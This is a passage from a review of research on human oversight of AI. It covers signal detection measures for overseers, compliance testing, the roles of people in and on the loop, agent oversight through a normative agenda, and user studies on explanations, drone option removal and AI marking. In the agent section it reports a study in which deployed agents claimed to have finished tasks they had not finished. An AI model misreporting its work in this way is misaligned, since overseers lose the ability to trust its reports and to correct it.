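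The best setting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If Ines moves from c = 0.22 to c = 1, she avoids about 14 needless flags but misses five or six more errors. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a needless flag. A missed error is probably much worse than that for an applicant who loses a job because of a wrong score.

An explanation that makes Ines more suspicious of every output will help her catch more errors, but she will also flag more correct outputs, and her d′ may not change. To show that an explanation helps her tell correct outputs from wrong ones, researchers have to measure how often she flags each kind.

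### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All these calculations depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. Researchers can often identify inaccurate outputs, for instance when a later test reveals the correct diagnosis. To identify unfair ones, as Langer and colleagues point out, they first have to choose a standard of fairness, and people disagree about which one to use.

Suppose the 200 outputs Ines checks are scores, and she is looking for unfair ones. One auditor counts a score as unfair only if the system treated two equally qualified applicants differently, and finds 20. A second auditor also objects to deductions for career breaks, because they mostly affect women, and counts 12 more scores as unfair. Ines flagged none of these 12. By the second standard, she caught only 16 of 32 unfair scores and wrongly flagged 18 of 168 fair ones. Her d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.24 and her c rises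 from 0.22 to 0.62, although she flagged the same scores.

Some unfairness, like the pattern in Ines's ranking, is visible only across many outputs. Gaube and colleagues therefore have one group of people monitor group fairness by reviewing data from many decisions over days or weeks, and another check individual outputs as they appear. The signal detection approach could still work if the reviewer judged whole batches of decisions, but she would need many batches and an agreed standard for each.

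### Testing for compliance

Regulators will face the same difficulty. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) described two extremes of compliance testing. At one, an auditor works through a checklist, checking for example whether there is a stop button and whether the oversight person has been told about automation bias. This is cheap, but the company might pass even if its staff never catch an error. At the other, researchers watch people supervise the system and record whether they detect bad outputs and overrule them when they should.

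The second approach would come much closer to answering Green, but it takes money, expertise and many test cases. In the invented case, Ines caught 16 of 20 errors, but with so few errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. A company might also have to repeat the test after updating the system or replacing staff, and a result from hiring may be weak evidence about medicine.

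Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. They don't say what score a company would need to pass. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available. The uncertainty would be hardest on small businesses without a compliance department.

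### Overseeing a decision and making it

An auditor has to know who the oversight person is before testing them. Baum and Laux (2026) address this in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, which Langer did not co-author, by distinguishing two roles that people often confuse. A human is "in the loop" if the process can't produce a decision without her, and "on the loop" if the system produces decisions by default but she can prevent or change them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

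In their view, human oversight always belongs to the second role. The person must also be prepared for the job and able to reduce risks substantially. An employee who has to click "approve" before each rejection goes out is in the loop, but she isn't overseeing anything if she approves every one without thinking. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a well-designed on-the-loop arrangement may protect people better than formally requiring a human to take part in every decision.

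Ines chooses the trainees and is also supposed to watch for unfairness in the ranking that helps her choose. Sterz and colleagues had used a similar example to show how such a conflict can undermine fitting intentions, since a manager who wants only the highest-rated candidates has a reason not to question the ratings. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes nobody else is available. They recommend that an independent person review the overall pattern of decisions, and that the system point out where the manager's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They also concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so how much oversight suffices remains open here too.

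### Overseeing AI agents

Checking every step of an AI agent's work would remove most of the benefit of using one. Baum and colleagues describe an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. Over a week it declines several meetings, each time for a good reason, but most of the people it turns away are students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The leader might approve each refusal on its own, but she cares about mentoring and would object to the pattern.

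They want her to set rules and limits in advance. This "normative agenda" covers what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which values it should consider and when it must hand a decision back to her. After inspecting the week's refusals, she might add that student supervision takes priority over interviews with journalists.

Baum and Langer developed this part of the paper together, and the contribution statement credits Langer with taking the lead. Baum conceived the project and wrote the manuscript. The idea draws on three older bodies of work. The first is the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to keep up because attention drifts, so with agents, more of the supervisor's work has to happen before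 and after the action.

Management theory describes a similar division of labour, in which a manager sets goals and limits, leaves the employee to work and assesses the results. But an employee learns what the organisation values through training and conversation, and the manager can ask her whether she sees why something matters. Baum and colleagues don't think a leader can rely on this with an AI agent, so she has to make her values explicit. They also draw on principal-agent theory from economics, which studies how people delegate work to someone who knows more about it than they do. They keep its tools, such as reporting duties and limits on authority, but not its assumption that the agent has interests of its own. They worry that an AI agent's behaviour may depart from the agenda because of how it was trained or because it drifts over time.

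They also hold that the leader must answer for harm within her role even if she could not have foreseen it, because she could have taken precautions. This is stricter than the 2024 formula, under which a person is responsible only if she knew enough. The two positions are compatible if owing people an explanation is a weaker kind of responsibility, and Baum and colleagues distinguish it from deserving blame.

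The proposal depends heavily on good records. Baum and colleagues cite a study of deployed agents in which some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. An overseer who relied on such reports would revise her agenda based on false information. Baum and colleagues conclude that if agents can't yet meet the requirements for this kind of oversight, organisations should postpone using them in high-risk settings. It is less clear whether the AI Act would also forbid such uses, because Article 14 ties the necessary oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context.

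## What experiments with users and oversight persons found

Before EIS began, Langer already had evidence that explanations can backfire. Researchers who study hiring often advise employers to tell applicants how a selection procedure works, because applicants who know more usually react better. In *Information as a double-edged sword* (2017), Langer, König and Fitili tested this advice on an automated interview. They showed 120 students a video in which a virtual character interviewed an applicant and adapted to the applicant's nonverbal behaviour. Some students first read detailed information about what the system analysed and why, while others read almost nothing. They recruited both computer science students and students from other fields, expecting the information to help those with less computer experience the most.

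Computer experience made no difference. The information made students feel better informed and more openly treated, which made the employer more attractive to them. But it also made the employer less attractive in a way these feelings didn't explain, and the two effects offset each other. The researchers suspected that the details had made people think more critically about the procedure, but they couldn't test this because they had varied only the amount of information.

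In *Spare me the details* (2021), Langer, Baum and colleagues therefore separated two kinds of information. Process information described what would happen, for example that the system would analyse what applicants said and how they said it. Process justification explained that the system was used because its designers had built it to predict job performance. The 124 participants, all students in Germany and more than half of them in psychology, read one kind, both or neither before watching an automated interview. Baum, Oster and Speith wrote the paper with three psychologists. The German research ministry funded both experiments.

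Justification worked better than process information, which sometimes made reactions worse. But neither made the employer more attractive than giving no information did. The researchers chose the sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could have missed a small benefit. Participants also had no job at stake, and they read about the procedure in general, not about why a system had rejected them. A rejected applicant might well want the details that these students found off-putting. The group's argument for putting trustworthiness before trust also implies that a critical reaction to a poor interview system is the right one.

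### Explanations for doctors

Doctors who use AI need to know when to rely on it, and they have little time to find out. Tim Hunsicker, a former EIS doctoral researcher, worked on this problem with Langer, König and five others in "Explanations as time-efficiency pitfalls in AI-assisted clinical decision-making" (*Human Factors*, 2026). Judging by the title, explanations can slow clinicians down. The delay may be justified if the explanations make diagnoses more accurate.

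Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, asked 87 optometrists to decide which patients needed an urgent referral for glaucoma. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI. Adding explanations didn't improve their accuracy further. Explanations added to an opaque model after the fact made the optometrists more likely to follow its wrong recommendations.

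Lay people may be easier to mislead than professionals. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, Xuhai Xu and colleagues at MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared several ways of supporting the diagnosis of skin conditions: a prediction with only a confidence score, similar images, heat maps and explanations written by a language model. Lay people tended to defer to the AI, while clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Digital Health Insights, describing what appears to be the same experiment, reports that clinicians' accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanations and by 25.8% with only the prediction, though the difference was not statistically significant. However, doctors' confidence matched their performance better when they had the explanations.

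Other results are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists judged 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. Explanations in the terms dermatologists use raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on moles) by 2.8 percentage points compared with AI without explanations. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025), six ophthalmologists checked photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Explanations added little to their overall accuracy, but the ophthalmologists worked faster with explanations than with the prediction alone.

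So explanations don't always take extra time. The difference may be that an explanation showing a doctor where to look saves her some searching, while one she has to read and check gives her more to do. The evidence on accuracy is more consistent. Most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, and explanations added a few points at best. This means the EIS model's link from information to better decisions is weak in many clinical tasks, at least with the explanations researchers have tried so far.

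### A drone with fewer buttons

Langer has also studied oversight with the computer scientist Anna Maria Feit and her colleague Cedric Faas at Saarland University. CPEC funded at least part of this work. Their first experiment concerned a system that protects people from mistakes by removing options.

In the experiment, 274 people recruited online watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. When the video stopped, participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each group with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine videos, the right action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because the researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one crash.

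Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, found that people with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than people in the other groups. They also felt they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. This fits the 2024 account of oversight by Sterz, who also co-authored this study, and colleagues, in which responsibility depends partly on knowledge and causal power. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers may remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice.

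People with one option also decided faster and more accurately, as expected, because the only action they could select was the right one. More surprisingly, people with two options did no better than people with six. If only one action was right, someone guessing would succeed half the time with two options and one time in six with all of them. But the AI always removed the least suitable actions, which participants could perhaps have ruled out themselves. The restriction improved performance only when it left one option and so nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require human oversight in such cases.

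It is less clear whether people shifted the blame to someone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't differ either, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options. Faas and colleagues also infer from the ratings that participants treated the AI as a moral agent. This seems too strong, because participants only rated the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone," and someone could agree with that while meaning only that the system caused the crash.

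The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so nobody was responsible for it according to the 2024 account, but people with several options still felt responsible. They may also have been thinking of earlier crashes they had caused by choosing badly, and people with one option would have had few of those.

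*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) had already reported other measurements from the same participants. Having only one option made people feel less autonomous and find the work less meaningful, and both effects grew over the ten videos. Among people with several options, those who felt more autonomous also performed better, perhaps because autonomy helps people concentrate, or just because people feel more in control when things are going well.

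### Checking an AI's marking

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025; presented at a conference in 2026) explored what support people would choose for themselves. The researchers invited twelve people with grading experience to workshops, six from computer science and six from psychology. Each group of three received two exercises with 41 student answers each, which an OpenAI model had already marked. The groups had 20 minutes to check the marks for all 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

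Most participants started by re-marking everything. All four groups later called this inefficient, and some participants said it had left them frustrated or bored. They then considered checking only the answers where they expected the AI to be less reliable, such as those with full marks or none. One participant checked answers with full marks and felt bad about only taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more than the rest of the group. These strategies would catch different errors, since someone who looks only for unfair fails will miss every mark that is too generous.

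In a second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out a button for accepting each mark, so that users wouldn't go back to grading. One added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors, and another drew the AI as a penguin that danced when a student had answered well. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI may be pleasant to work with but harder to judge impartially.

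Participants also asked for confidence scores and wanted to know how the AI had reached its marks. The 2021 stakeholder model lacked such direct requests, because its list of desiderata came from what researchers had written. But the glaucoma results show that people can want explanations that don't help them.

Three researchers coded the recordings, one with a background in computer science and philosophy and two from work and organizational psychology. The team used a framework from psychology called SMART, which describes good work as stimulating and tolerable, giving people mastery and autonomy, and connecting them with others. They combined it with the participants' wishes to produce twelve points for designers to consider. For example, an interface could show borderline cases separately, or show how a correction had changed the results. Nobody built the interfaces or counted how many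 marking errors participants found, so the twelve points are still hypotheses about effective oversight.

### Three months of reading chats

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), including Langer and Baum, then tried some of these ideas in a real job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week, saying how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers followed the tutors for three months through weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires.

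By the first workshop, after six weeks, the tutors found the task repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. It hadn't yet, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before it affected students. The team used the feedback only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions. The tutors therefore had almost no causal power, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, and redesigning the screen could not have fixed this.

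The researchers introduced the revised assistant together with five new features.

| Change | How tutors responded |
| --- | --- |
| Filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Valued the control and picked more interesting conversations |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Felt "a sense of community" and wanted to include students |
| Comments on their feedback | Found them useful but wanted them more often |
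| Assistant revised in line with their feedback | Saw more purpose in the task, but still doubted that further feedback would matter |
| Saving conversations for later | Said little about it; one used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Felt little connection, probably because students were anonymous and couldn't reply; some used them to correct specific problems |

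After the changes, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. But seven also rated the task as no more relational, or less so, although they had praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that a little contact made the tutors notice how much more was missing. The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, and all the changes came at once near the end of term, so the questionnaires can't show which change had which effect, or whether the interface was responsible at all.

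The tutors' trouble with standards is more informative because it doesn't depend on comparing scores. They disagreed about how much help the assistant should give, and one noticed that they had judged the same behaviour in opposite ways in two conversations. The tutors asked for a common standard. Faas and colleagues respond that an interface can show people where they disagree, but someone with authority over the system has to decide what the system should do. Their argument draws on Baum's philosophical work on combining conflicting moral judgements and on his signal detection paper with Langer and Schlicker, which had raised the same problem in theory.

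### From these tasks to real oversight jobs

Boredom and doubts about the point of the work are the findings most likely to apply to other work, probably including the review of large numbers of chatbot conversations or automated decisions. They appeared within 20 minutes in the marking exercise and persisted for three months among the tutors, who described them in their own words. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because much the same team ran both and sorted the answers using the same model of good work.

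Autonomy mattered in the drone experiment but was hardly an issue for the tutors, who could choose which conversations to read and how to judge them. Designers therefore can't assume that all overseers have the same needs. People in a control room may need more freedom, while people reviewing chats may need clearer goals and some sign that their work has an effect.

The drone results are harder to apply elsewhere. Participants had no experience of the job and faced ten emergencies in under seven minutes of video, whereas a real overseer might wait weeks for one. A sound also alerted them when something was wrong. A hiring manager like Ines gets no such signal when a ranking is unfair, and noticing the problem may be the hardest part of her job. The AI was always right about which actions were safe until the last video. A real system might sometimes grey out the only safe action, and then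 the person could not prevent the accident even if she knew what to do.

None of the three oversight projects measured how many wrong outputs people caught and how many correct ones they flagged by mistake. The tutors may have felt more competent in the last weeks of term without getting better at spotting bad answers. To find out, researchers could give a redesigned interface to some working overseers but not others, add known errors to the material both groups review, and compare both rates over several months. The study would need many more participants than the eight tutors.
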